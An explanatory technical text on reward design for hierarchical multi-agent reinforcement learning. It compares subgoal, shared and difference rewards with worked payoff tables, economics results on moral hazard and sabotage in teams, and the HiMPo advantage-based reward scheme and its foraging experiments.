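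Ahilan and Dayan did not test Cooperative Coordination with more than three workers. FMH handled ten workers on the communication task, but each worker's target in that task could be right or wrong independently of the others, so the number of possible combinations of targets mattered much less.

### Five coordination problems and where the manager leaves them

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) identifies five causes of poor coordination among independent learners, its term for agents that share one reward and cannot see what the others do. Each agent has to work out its part without knowing why its rewards vary.

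The cause called Pareto-selection is the problem the three robots had with their six good plans. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and the problem arises when several such outcomes exist and the plans leading to them are incompatible. A manager's message removes the problem because one agent chooses the whole plan. The problem would return if two managers of equal rank directed the same workers.

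Another cause, the shadowed equilibrium, arises when the best plan is also the one that goes most badly wrong if somebody makes a mistake. Matignon and colleagues illustrate it with the climbing game, in which both agents receive the amount shown:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

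The agents do best when both play action a. But while agent 2 is still choosing at random, a earns agent 1 an average of −6.33, b earns −5.67 and c earns 1.67. So c looks best to agent 1, and agent 2's early experiments steer it away from action a. In trials, ordinary Q-learners found the best pair 16 percent of the time. A version that ignored bad results, on the assumption that the other agent would soon stop causing them, found it every time. Its success rate fell to 7 percent when some of the payoffs became random, because some bad results then came from chance.

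Under a feudal manager, a worker ordered to play a is rewarded for playing a, so the −30 does not deter it. The manager receives the −30 instead. If each worker obeys 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two actions at random, ordering both to play a earns the manager about 6.3 on average, and ordering both to play c earns about 4.2. At 80 percent obedience, the figures are about 2.4 and 3.3, so the cautious order is better. The manager now faces the shadowed equilibrium, and it gives up on the best plan for much the same reason that a manager with half-trained workers gives up on a distant goal.

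Experimentation by teammates, which Matignon and colleagues call alter-exploration, moves up in the same way. If each of n agents tries a random action with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them does so at a given step is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

At ε = 0.1, the chance that at least one agent explores at a given step is 27 percent for three agents and 65 percent for ten. An FMH worker's reward depends on its distance to its own landmark, so other workers' exploration hardly affects it unless they collide with the worker, but the manager's reward reflects exploration by all the workers.

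Non-stationarity also becomes mainly the manager's problem, and it eases once the workers are competent. The manager's messages don't reduce the remaining cause, stochasticity, which is chance in the environment itself. A worker whose reward doesn't depend on its colleagues has fewer possible explanations for a poor result. The manager receives a single reward, which may be low because it gave a bad order, because a worker carried out a good order badly, or because of bad luck.

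Matignon and colleagues also found that these difficulties grow quickly with team size. They tested teams of two to five agents on a different game with noisy rewards, and gave the larger teams more practice. Ordinary Q-learners found a best joint action in at least 98 percent of trials with two and three agents, but in 6 percent with four and 10 percent with five.

They acknowledged that their list might be incomplete. It covers games in which every agent sees the full state and receives the same reward. In a feudal hierarchy, the agents see different things and earn different rewards, which creates further ways to fail.

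### Every subgoal met and the task undone

The simplest of these failures is a duplicate assignment. If the manager sends two workers to the red target and both arrive, both earn the highest reward available to them, and another target stays uncovered. Nothing in FMH prevents this, so the manager has to learn from the task reward to avoid duplicates.

A designer can rule out duplicate assignments in advance. *HM3D-M3* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of simulated agents search buildings for several things at once, includes a learned assigner that scores every pairing of agent and goal. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way of finding the best one-to-one matching, then uses the scores to assign goals so that no two agents get the same one. Agents left without a goal explore. The assigner recomputes the matching whenever an agent finds a goal, runs out of things to do or detects a new candidate.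 In Cooperative Coordination, the one-to-one rule would cut the 216 assignments to 6 × 5 × 4 = 120, of which 1 in 20 would be fully correct.

The rule also suits only tasks where one worker is enough for each target. In the benchmark that Yuan and colleagues built, some targets count only if every agent chooses them in the same step. A manager restricted to one worker per target would fail on all of these targets.

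Another difference is that the agents in *HM3D-M3* watch for every goal not yet found, so an agent that passes another agent's goal claims it. An FMH worker would get no reward for doing this.

Subgoals that are each sensible alone can also conflict when workers pursue them together. In a pursuit game that Matignon and colleagues used, two predators chase one prey on a grid. They catch it when both are next to it and one moves onto its square while the other stays put. Each then receives 10. If one moves in without support, or both end up on the same square, each loses 50. The experiment had no manager, but if one ordered both predators to the prey's square, they could obey perfectly, arrive together and lose 50 each. The manager would have to order one to move in and the other to wait alongside, and it must not send the first in before the second has arrived. A manager that repeats every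 message for eight steps, as in FMH, would struggle with the timing.

Workers' paths can also cross, as in the example of the three robots. The manager in Cooperative Coordination had only an indirect reason to avoid plans that led to collisions, since its reward did not include them and they affected it only through lost time. The workers had to prevent collisions themselves, as they could see one another and were penalized for their own. That worked when the harm fell on the agent that caused it, but a worker that gains by getting in another's way has no such reason to be careful.

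### What a worker knows and its manager doesn't

In Ahilan and Dayan's tasks, the workers observe nothing about the targets that would change the manager's orders. In many other settings, the workers have information the manager lacks, because they are the first to find a blocked path or a target that has gone.

If worker 2 finds the route to landmark 5 shut, a shared reward would give it a reason to tell the manager, because a better plan would raise its own reward. In FMH, the worker's reward is based on its distance to landmark 5, so a report helps it only if the manager responds with an easier goal. The worker therefore also has a reason to report a clear route as shut when the landmark is far away. FMH has no channel from the workers back to the manager, and Ahilan and Dayan left for later work the question of how a manager might give workers an incentive to share what they find.

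Economists have studied the same difficulty in firms. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a company with two divisions. Each division must suit its decision to local conditions, such as its customers' tastes, but both gain if their decisions are close together. Only a division's own manager knows its local conditions, and each manager cares more about their own division's profits than the company's. Either the managers report to a headquarters that makes both decisions, or they talk to each other and each decides for their own division. Their messages have no direct effect on profits, and nobody can check whether they are true.

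Alonso and colleagues show why headquarters need not be the better choice even when coordination matters a great deal. Suppose one division would do best with a design at 10 on some scale and the other with a design at 0, and headquarters sets both at about 5. The first division can foresee the compromise and report 20, which would raise it to 10. Headquarters learns to discount such reports, and they become less informative. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more, and the divisions are more tempted to exaggerate. If the divisions decide for themselves, they have less reason to exaggerate as coordination becomes more important, because both stand to lose more from a mismatch and so listen to each other.

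Reports to headquarters are still more informative than messages between divisions, because a division's interests are closer to the company's than to the other division's. But this gap narrows, and eventually closes, as coordination becomes more important. Deciding locally then has the advantage that the manager who knows the local conditions makes each decision. In the model, deciding locally is better when the two divisions' interests are close enough, even if coordination is extremely important.

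FMH workers would meet that condition only if their rewards overlapped, and reward hiding keeps their rewards separate, so letting them settle matters among themselves is not an obvious remedy. A more promising one is to have the manager commit in advance to how it will respond to reports. The model assumes that headquarters cannot do this, but according to economic theory, central control is never worse than local control when it can. A software designer could fix a manager's response to each report, for example by guaranteeing that a worker who reports a blocked route loses no reward. A manager that is still learning changes its responses, so its workers would have no such guarantee.

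## When workers gain at one another's expense

A worker can also harm the team without hiding anything from its manager. For example, a robot might delay another by pushing past it on the way to its own target. The delay is a spillover, an effect of one worker's actions on another worker's reward, or on the task, that is not included in the first worker's own reward. When workers are rewarded for reaching subgoals, such an action can increase a worker's reward even when the team as a whole does worse.

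Ahilan and Dayan accepted that separate rewards would keep the workers from being fully cooperative. They wanted the team to look cooperative to an outside observer who watches only how well it does the task. Among themselves, the workers play a mixed-motive game, in which their interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two robots in one corridor both lose if they crash, but each does better if the other gives way.

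Ahilan and Dayan suggested that competition between workers might sometimes help, as it does in generative adversarial networks, but they did not test the idea. There, one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real photographs. As the detector improves, the image-maker can raise its reward only by making more convincing images, which is what the designer wants. A manager could similarly reward one worker for building something and another for finding its faults. This works only if the workers have no easier way to win. The image-maker cannot damage the detector, but a robot in a corridor can get ahead by shoving another robot aside.

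### Careful or fast

Suppose a manager sends two workers down one corridor to fetch parts from different shelves. Each can drive carefully or fast. Driving carefully earns a worker 3 in subgoal reward, and driving fast earns it 4 because it arrives sooner. But a fast worker forces the other to brake and wait, which costs the other 2. To keep the sums simple, let the task reward be the total of what the two workers earn. In each cell, worker A's reward comes first:

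| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B drives carefully, A earns 4 by driving fast and 3 by driving carefully. If B drives fast, A earns 2 by driving fast and 1 by driving carefully. Driving fast is therefore A's dominant action, and B's too by the same reasoning. Both drive fast and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both drove carefully. The team's total falls from 6 to 5 when one worker drives fast and to 4 when both do.

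This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves them all worse off. The dilemma comes from the reward scheme, not the corridor alone, because the scheme rewards each worker for its own trip and ignores the delay it causes the others.

Practice doesn't help, because A always earns more by driving fast. If B is careful with probability p, A earns 1 + 2p on average by driving carefully and 2 + 2p by driving fast. The gap is 1 whatever p is, so A has the same incentive to drive fast at every stage of B's learning. Steady feedback is one of the main benefits of subgoal rewards, but here the workers learn a harmful habit from it. A's reward falls from 4 to 2 as B speeds up, but A would earn only 1 by slowing down.

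An action that reduces another worker's reward can still raise the team's total. If driving fast reduced the other worker's reward by only 0.5, two fast workers would earn 3.5 each and the team's total would rise to 7. Separate rewards lead workers to lower the team's total when an action takes more reward from the others than it gives the worker who chooses it.

An FMH manager couldn't tell the workers to drive carefully in the corridor, because its messages only name landmarks. It could learn to send them to shelves in different corridors, or to send them one at a time and accept the delay, but it would have to learn this from the task reward.

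### Charging for the harm

The designer could instead penalize each worker for driving fast. With a penalty of 1.5, a fast worker earns 2.5 if the other is careful and 0.5 if the other is fast, while a careful worker still earns 3 and 1 in the same two cases. Careful driving is now dominant, and the total returns to 6. Any penalty above 1 has this effect. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, compare this kind of change to the rules against insider trading. The risk of prosecution discourages trades that enrich the trader at the economy's expense, which brings the trader's interests closer to everyone else's.

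FMH's collision penalty of 1 works in a similar way and was a fairly strong deterrent. Future rewards were discounted by a quarter with every step, so being d units closer to a landmark for the rest of an episode was worth at most 4d. A single collision was therefore worthwhile only if it kept the worker more than a quarter of a unit closer for the rest of the episode. For scale, the whole area in the similar cooperative navigation task is two units wide.

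Ahilan and Dayan measured only one kind of harm between workers, collisions, and reported no runs in which FMH workers could collide without a penalty. Their results are consistent with the idea that workers with separate rewards learn to avoid harming each other when doing so lowers their own reward. The prediction that such workers will also harm each other when it doesn't lower their own reward comes from theory and from experiments on teams without a manager.

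The collision cost differs from the penalty in the corridor in one respect, because it falls on every agent in the collision, including one that did nothing wrong. Suppose the two workers collide once whenever at least one of them is fast, and both then lose 1.5:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| A is fast | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A worker now does better to drive carefully if its colleague does, but it should still drive fast if its colleague drives fast. The dilemma has become a coordination problem with a good equilibrium and a bad one, and workers that start out driving fast may keep doing so, with a total of 1. Penalizing only the worker at fault would avoid this, but someone would have to determine which one that was. Penalizing both at least gives the worker not at fault a reason to get out of the way.

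The size of the penalty also matters once conditions vary. Suppose an urgent order makes driving fast worth 6 to one worker on one trip. The other worker still loses 2, so the team's total is 7 if the first worker hurries, compared with 6 if both drive carefully. With a penalty of 2, the worker will hurry, because 6 − 2 is more than the 3 it would earn by driving carefully. With a penalty of 4, it won't. Any penalty between 1 and 3 leads to the right choice on both ordinary and urgent trips. But if hurrying could have any value, only a penalty equal to the harm is always right, so the designer has to know in advance what the harm is and how large it is.

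### Paying each worker for the difference it makes

A difference reward avoids listing harms one by one. Each worker receives the team's score minus the score the team would have had if this worker had taken some default action while everybody else did the same as before:

worker's reward = (team's score) − (team's score if this worker had taken the default action)

With careful driving as the default, worker A's rewards come out as follows:

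| | Team's total | Total if A had been careful | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A fast, B careful | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| A careful, B fast | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both fast | 4 | 5 | −1 |

A gets −1 for driving fast and 0 for driving carefully, whatever B does. The subtracted term does not depend on A's action, so any change in A's behaviour changes A's reward by exactly as much as it changes the team's total. The penalty of 2 produces the same gap, since a fast worker penalised for the whole harm also ends up 1 worse off.

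Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the "wonderful life utility" in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. In many tasks the natural default is the worker's absence, as in the film, but any default gives the right incentive. If the default were fast driving, a careful worker would score +1 and a fast one 0.

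Wolpert and Tumer also derived a version they named the "aristocrat utility", which compares the worker's action with its average action. For a worker that drives fast half the time, it gives −0.5 for driving fast and +0.5 for driving carefully. It has the clearest signal of the family, but it is circular because the average depends on how often the worker takes each action, and the reward changes those frequencies. Wolpert and Tumer found it easier in practice to use a fixed default close to the worker's expected action.

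The difficulty is calculating how the team would have scored in a situation that never happened. This is easy with a four-cell table, but in a real warehouse it takes a simulator or a good model of the task, together with a record of what everyone did. An FMH worker, by contrast, can calculate its reward on its own.

Rewarding workers this way would also abandon reward hiding. If the manager named the wrong shelf, a worker on a difference reward would do better by ignoring the order, and while the manager was still learning, its workers would have no reason to learn to obey. A designer might keep reward hiding and still penalise workers for hindering one another by computing the difference reward from the sum of the workers' subgoal rewards instead of the team's score. Each worker would then earn reward for following its own orders, minus any subgoal reward the other workers lost because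 of its behaviour. Ahilan and Dayan did not try this combination.

### One score for both workers

Giving both workers the team's total is simpler because it removes the conflict without anyone having to calculate what might have happened. Each worker then earns 6 if both drive carefully, 5 if one drives fast and 4 if both do, so each does better by driving carefully whatever the other does.

Rewarding workers on their total brings back the credit problem. If A changes from fast to careful on the same trip that B changes from careful to fast, the total is 5 both before and after, so A can't learn from its reward that it improved.

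The example extends easily to larger teams. Let each worker still gain 1 by driving fast, and let the harm of 2 fall evenly on all its colleagues. A team of N workers with k of them driving fast then has a total of 3N − k. The table shows what happens to a worker's reward when it switches from careful to fast, and how much that reward typically swings (its standard deviation) if every colleague chooses by tossing a coin:

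| Reward | Effect of switching to fast | Swing, 2 workers | Swing, 10 workers | Swing, 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal reward | +1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Team's total | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Difference reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subgoal reward becomes a clearer signal as the team grows, but it is still higher for the wrong action. The right action raises the team's total, but in a team of 100 the colleagues' choices move that total about five times as much as the worker's own choice does. The number of trials needed to detect the effect of the worker's choice grows with the square of the variation caused by colleagues, so a worker in a team of 100 needs about a hundred times as many trials as a worker in a pair. The zeros in the last row depend on the example's assumption that each worker adds to or subtracts from the total independently of the others. Where workers' effects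 interact, some noise remains.

### Two conditions that pull apart

Wolpert and Tumer stated the general problem of choosing a private reward for each learner in a large group when the designer cares about one overall score. They proposed that the reward should be aligned with the team's score, so that any change in an agent's actions that raises its own reward also raises the team's score when the others' actions stay the same. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends mainly on the agent's own actions. They measured learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio, comparing how much the reward changes when the agent acts differently with how much it changes when the others do.

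The team's score is perfectly aligned because it counts an agent's effects on everyone, but it also changes with everyone's actions, which makes it hard to learn from. A reward for an agent's own subgoal is easier to learn from but less aligned. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, report that in general no set of rewards can be both fully aligned and free of other agents' influence for every agent. Difference rewards are a compromise that is always aligned and usually removes much of the noise from other agents' actions.

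Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the conflict with stock options. Options align employees' interests with their company's, because employees gain when the share price rises. But options work better in small companies than in large ones, because employees of a large company can hardly see how their own work affects the price.

FMH's subgoal rewards are easy to learn from, but they are aligned only when the manager sets the right subgoals and the workers do not get in each other's way. FMH scored well with up to ten listeners in Cooperative Communication, but those listeners could not affect one another, so the scores are little evidence of how a larger team would cope when workers' actions affect one another.

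Tumer and Wolpert tested how well groups learn from each kind of reward. Each agent controlled one slightly faulty measuring device and decided whether to include it in a set, to bring the set's average error as close to zero as possible. In results averaged over 1,000 runs, groups of 100 agents that shared the overall score had trouble learning and did worse than a simple search program with no learning. Agents rewarded with the aristocrat utility did best, and their lead over the search program grew to a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices. Only they made effective use of the additional devices, so the choice of what to subtract mattered a good deal, even among rewards that were all aligned.

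### Experiments with selfish agents

Tumer and Agogino ran the comparison on a task where agents could take tokens that others might have collected. Forty agents moved about a 20-by-20 grid for 20 steps at a time. The squares held tokens worth between 0 and 1, and each token disappeared once an agent took it. The most valuable ones lay in one corner, with a second group near the centre, where the agents started. The team's score was the total value of the tokens collected.

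Agents rewarded only for the value of their own tokens did worse than agents that moved at random, because they all went to the rich corner, which did not have enough for everyone. Agents that shared the team's score did slightly better but learned slowly. Both groups got worse early in training, and only the agents that shared a score recovered. Agents trained on difference rewards did very well, and came close to the best possible result when the default action was an average of their available moves. With 100 agents on a larger grid, the shared score was even harder to learn from.

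The damage selfish agents did depended on where the tokens were. When tokens of medium value surrounded the rich corner, the agents crowding toward it collected plenty on the way, and selfish agents did much better. When the rich patches were placed at random with poor areas between them, selfish agents did worse again. This fits the rule from the corridor that a selfish agent harms the team only when it gains less than the others lose.

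A smaller case shows this with two agents and two tokens, worth 5 and 10. Agent 2 can take either token in one move, and agent 1 needs two moves to reach the 10. If agent 2 takes the 10, agent 1 gets nothing and the team collects 10. If agent 2 takes the 5, agent 1 collects the 10 and the team has 15. Agents that earn the value of their own tokens settle on the first outcome, where neither can do better by changing only its own moves. Under a difference reward, agent 2 earns nothing for taking the 10, because agent 1 would have collected it anyway, and earns 5 for taking the 5.

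Data networks have the same problem. Routers commonly send each packet by the route that looks quickest for it, ignoring the bottlenecks this causes for others. In simulations, Wolpert and Tumer gave the routers difference rewards, and the network carried substantially more traffic than under the best possible version of the usual method, even though that method had more information. Tumer and Agogino reported a threefold improvement over conventional routing, and said that difference rewards avoided Braess's paradox, in which adding a link to a network slows it down.

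All of these experiments are more than twenty years old and used simple learners on small problems. Tumer and Agogino made up two of their three token layouts and generated the third at random, and they called the rich-corner layout the most unnatural. Most importantly for feudal hierarchies, none of the agents had a manager. A manager that saw the whole grid could have prevented much of the crowding by sending the forty agents to forty different areas, so the results for selfish agents probably overstate the harm that FMH workers would do on the same grid. But a manager cannot remove spillovers that come from how the workers carry out their orders, and one that was still learning might well send every worker to the rich corner.

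More levels of management can also create new conflicts. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that badly specified rewards for the middle levels can make sub-managers compete with each other. If the two workers in the corridor answered to different sub-managers, each rewarded only for its own worker's deliveries, neither sub-manager would have a reason to slow its worker down.

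### Free riding

Economists have studied the same choice between individual and shared rewards for people who work in teams. They use the term moral hazard when someone can choose how hard or how carefully to work, while others cannot see what that person does and bear some of the consequences. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) examines free riding and competition, which arise only when there are several such people.

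Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* start with a team whose total output is the only thing anybody can observe. Pay can then depend only on that total, and in a partnership the members' shares must add up to it. Suppose there are two partners, and each can make an effort that costs them 3 and adds 4 to the output. Each effort would leave the partnership better off by 1, but a partner who receives half the output gets back only 2, so neither makes the effort. Each partner would need more than three quarters of what they add, and two shares of that size come to more than the whole.

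Holmstrom proposed adding a principal, such as the owner of a firm, who does not have to pay out everything the team produces. The owner could pay each worker 4 if output reaches 8 and nothing if it falls short. A worker whose colleague makes the effort would then lose 4 by shirking and save only 3. If one of them shirks anyway, the owner keeps the 4 that the other produced. Holmstrom concluded that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships that divide their output among the members.

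This kind of free riding is less of a threat to learning programs because a designer can give every agent the team's whole score, whereas money has to be divided among workers. An agent that gained the full 4 from an effort and lost 3 by making it would make the effort. When agents that each receive the team's score fail, as the DDPG agents did, noise is a more likely explanation than shirking.

The partners' problem would return if the rewards represented a scarce resource. Ahilan and Dayan suggest that a manager might learn to allocate money, computation or communication bandwidth among its workers. With a fixed budget, a larger share for one worker leaves less for the rest, so a worker could gain by making itself look more deserving than the others.

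Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that Holmstrom's scheme also generally fails to produce the best effort levels among people who dislike risk, because each can lose pay through events they do not control. Standard learning agents maximise their average return and so are indifferent to risk, but they learn poorly from an all-or-nothing reward. A worker's effort is rewarded only when all the other workers also do their part. With ten workers that each manage this 90 percent of the time, a worker that does everything right would still get no reward on 61 percent of its attempts.

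### Sabotage

In the corridor, the harm to the other worker is a side effect. A fast driver would be just as well off if the other worker lost nothing. That changes when pay depends on how workers compare. Suppose the manager adds a bonus of 4 for whichever worker earns more, and splits it if they tie:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| A is fast | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

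The gain from driving fast has gone up from 1 to 3, so a penalty of 1.5 no longer prevents it. Now there is also a third option, in which a worker drives carefully but leaves a crate in its colleague's way, which again lowers the colleague's reward by 2. Under plain subgoal rewards, the worker gains nothing from this, because it gets 3 with or without the crate. With the bonus, the crate turns a tie into a win and raises the worker's reward from 5 to 7, so the worker is now rewarded for the harm itself.

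In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) studied this problem in firms. Managers often say that narrow pay differences keep the peace among staff, though one might expect narrow differences to discourage the best workers. Lazear showed that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, narrowing the differences reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm, and that some narrowing is efficient among the workers being compared. In the corridor, cutting the bonus from 4 to 1 would lower the value of the crate from 2 to 0.5.

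FMH does not compare workers with each other, so its workers gain nothing from a colleague's failure as such. A designer who wanted the benefits of competition that Ahilan and Dayan mention would have to be careful, because in Holmstrom's model competition is useful only for the information that comparing workers provides. If two robots are both slow, for example, the cause may be a wet floor, and a manager that compares them can avoid blaming either. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) review five decades of this research in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* and report that either collective pay or relative evaluation can be better, depending on the organisation.

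Workers may also have a reason to sabotage each other when nobody ranks them. In *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010), team members harm their colleagues' work to influence the owner, who might otherwise choose a reward scheme that suits them less well. A feudal manager that learns from results is open to the same manipulation in principle. A worker might hinder a colleague so that the manager learns to send the colleague to the distant landmarks and keep the near ones, which bring more reward, for the saboteur, which seems more reliable.

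The workers in the 2019 experiments were too short-sighted for this. A worker's return gave little weight to anything beyond the eight steps of a message and covered only one episode, while the manager learned over thousands. Workers that valued the distant future more, or that kept learning over a long deployment, would have more to gain by it. Bose and colleagues' remedy is for the owner to commit to paying every member the same, whatever their abilities. For learning workers, that would mean returning to a shared score, which would bring back the credit problem that subgoal rewards were meant to solve.

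## Paying workers by the manager's own estimate of success

FMH's distance-based rewards work when every useful goal is a place, but distance is much harder to define for goals like "leave some food for later" or "search where nobody has looked". *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Marzi, Alippi and Cini, introduces HiMPo (Hierarchical Message-Passing Policy), which replaces the hand-written reward with a number the manager computes as it learns. A worker's reward is positive when things go better than its manager predicted and negative when they go worse.

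### Pay without a distance

A HiMPo manager sends a goal and leaves it in force for several steps. It also learns a value function, and its advantage for a goal compares the result with that function's estimate:

advantage = (task reward collected under the goal) + γ × (return expected afterwards) − (return expected beforehand)

Suppose a manager expects a return of 10 when it sends a worker a goal that lasts five steps. The worker collects a reward of 3 over those steps and ends in a state from which the manager expects 9. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the advantage is 3 + 9 − 10 = 2. HiMPo divides this evenly over the five steps, so the worker earns 0.4 per step. If the worker had collected only 1 and ended in a state from which the manager expected 7, the advantage would have been −2 and the worker would have earned −0.4 per step.

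Unlike a difference reward, the advantage needs only the manager's estimates, so no simulator is required.

The goal itself does not appear in the sum, so HiMPo workers get no reward simply for following it. They don't receive the task reward directly either. FMH fully rewards a worker for achieving a bad goal, but in HiMPo that worker usually gets little reward because the outcome is poor.

A goal in HiMPo is a list of 64 numbers with no fixed meaning. The worker observes the list along with its surroundings and learns which responses lead to better results than the manager predicted, while the manager learns which lists lead to good results. This avoids the main objection to FMH's experiments, that the designer had already supplied the right goals. But the manager and its workers have to develop a shared meaning for the lists while they learn everything else.

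It also becomes harder to tell whether the manager or the worker is responsible for a bad result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a second credit problem, alongside finding out which step led to the reward. HiMPo deals with part of this problem through the worker's own critic, which takes the goal as input, so training compares a worker's reward with what that worker usually receives under similar goals.

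### Three levels of reward

The managers in HiMPo are neural networks that combine what the workers observe, whereas the manager in FMH was a robot in the world. At each step, nearby workers exchange messages, the workers send summaries of their observations up to the managers, and the managers send goals down. FMH had no channel for workers to send such summaries to their manager.

With three levels, a top manager directs several sub-managers, and each sub-manager directs a group of workers. A sub-manager's goal lasts α steps and the top manager's lasts K times as long. Every goal has a reward of its own:

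manager's reward for a goal to a sub-manager = average task reward per worker in that sub-manager's group over the next K × α steps

sub-manager's reward for a goal to a worker = (manager's advantage) ÷ K + task reward that this worker collects over the next α steps

worker's reward at each step = (sub-manager's advantage) ÷ α

Let K be 2 and α be 5, and suppose a group has two workers, A and B. Over ten steps A collects a reward of 6 and B collects 4, so the manager's reward for its goal is their average, 5. The manager estimated the return at 20 before these steps and 17 after them, so its advantage is 5 + 17 − 20 = 2. The sub-manager sent each worker two goals in that time, so each goal's share of the advantage is 1.

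A collected 4 of its 6 in the first five steps, so the sub-manager's reward for A's first goal is 1 + 4 = 5. If the sub-manager expected 12 from A before these steps and 9.5 after them, its advantage is 5 + 9.5 − 12 = 2.5, and A earns 0.5 per step. B collected only 1 in the same five steps. With the same expectations, B's goal brings the sub-manager a reward of 2 and an advantage of −0.5, so B earns −0.1 per step even though the group did well.

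This divides credit more finely than FMH's single average score. With only two levels, the manager judges each worker by that worker's own task reward, without averaging. Marzi and colleagues say the two-level version also suits settings where the workers' interests partly conflict, whereas the three-level version assumes they are on the same side.

The paper does not test its warning about competing sub-managers, but badly specified rewards could cause such competition. If each sub-manager were responsible for a region and rewarded with the total its workers collected, it would gain by attracting workers from the next region, even if they were more useful there. HiMPo uses the average per worker, so a larger group is not better in itself. The average covers the workers who belonged to the group when the manager sent the goal, so a sub-manager cannot raise it by sending a weak worker to another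 region.

If the old sub-manager's estimate stopped at the border, a worker that crossed it would get no credit for arriving somewhere useful. HiMPo therefore uses the new sub-manager's estimate of the return expected after the move. In tests, including this estimate for a short time worked better than leaving it out. Including a long series of later estimates worked less well because it made it harder to tell which goal had helped.

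### What the theorems prove

Marzi and colleagues prove that each level's reward is aligned with the overall objective, mainly by showing that the manager's intermediate estimates cancel out. Suppose a worker receives three goals in an episode and collects 3, 2 and 4 under them. The manager estimates that 10 remains to be collected at the start, 9 after the first goal, 7 after the second and 0 at the end. The worker's reward for each goal is the advantage, which is the amount collected plus the new estimate minus the previous one. The three advantages are 3 + 9 − 10 = 2, 2 + 7 − 9 = 0 and 4 + 0 − 7 = −3. They add up to −1, which is the total collected, 9, minus the first estimate, 10. The worker can't change the first estimate, so it can raise its total reward only by raising the total collected.

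The result depends on the assumptions that the policies at the other levels stay fixed while one level learns, that the discount factors are close to 1, and that goals do not last too long. The workers must also be alike, with the same kinds of observations, actions and rewards, so that they all have the same expected return.

In the experiments γ was 0.99 at every level, but a worker applies it at every step and a manager applies it once per goal. If a goal lasts five steps, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 82 percent of its value for the manager and only 37 percent for the worker. Because of this difference, the manager's expectations no longer cancel exactly. If the manager overrates some part of the map by 4, a worker gains about 4 by going there and loses it again when it leaves. If it leaves 50 steps later, the loss counts for only about 60 percent as much as the gain. A worker could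 therefore gain extra reward from its manager's mistakes until the manager corrected them. The paper does not report any cases of this.

In practice HiMPo trains all levels at once, because training them in turn would require more experience. As the manager learns, its expectations change, and so does the workers' reward. The theorems do not show that the team's results improve under these conditions or that training converges. The evidence that this is harmless comes from an earlier experiment with a single worker. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019), whose proof also does not cover training both levels at once, found that training them on the same batch of experience was about twice as fast as alternating between them and did not hurt performance. It did not test this with several workers, whose learning also affects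 one another.

The objective in the theorems is the expected return of a typical worker, not the team's total. Since the workers are alike and share one policy, what is best for one is best for all if they all change together. But each worker learns from its own experience, in which the others' behaviour is part of the environment. In the corridor from the previous section, the best shared policy is to drive carefully, but each worker's own experience still favours driving fast. Subtracting the manager's expectation does not change that in a two-level hierarchy.

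A third level helps a little. If both workers have the same sub-manager, their rewards include a share of the group's average, which falls by 0.5 when one of them starts to drive fast. This reduces that worker's gain from driving fast from 1 to 0.5. Sharing the average deters harmful behaviour only when the harm is more than three times the gain for a pair of workers, or more than eleven times for a group of ten.

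### Eating now or staying alive longer

Marzi and colleagues tested HiMPo on a foraging task in which ten agents search a grid for food. One agent can pick up a small item, but a large one needs at least two. An agent that eats an item earns reward immediately. If it instead carries the item to a marked place in the middle of the map, it earns nothing, but the episode gets longer by 10 steps for a small item and 20 for a large one. An episode starts with 100 steps and can last up to 500. All ten agents benefit from the extra time, including those that ate everything they found, so agents can free ride on those that carry food.

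The easy version has a 9 by 9 grid with 8 items, and the hard version has a 15 by 15 grid with 12. One manager directed all ten workers and sent new goals every five steps. Marzi and colleagues compared HiMPo with five other PPO-based methods and averaged the results over eight runs. Two of the five were hierarchical methods in which all the agents learned a single policy from the task reward.

All six methods could achieve high returns on the easy version. On the hard version, only HiMPo's workers learned to deliver food, while the agents trained by the other five methods learned to eat what they found.

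To find out how much the reward scheme contributed, they kept the hierarchy and changed only what the workers earned. The table gives the average return, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Workers' reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage (HiMPo) | 1467 ± 183 | 1221 ± 138 | 1168 ± 155 |
| Advantage plus task reward | 1682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 |
| Task reward only | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 |

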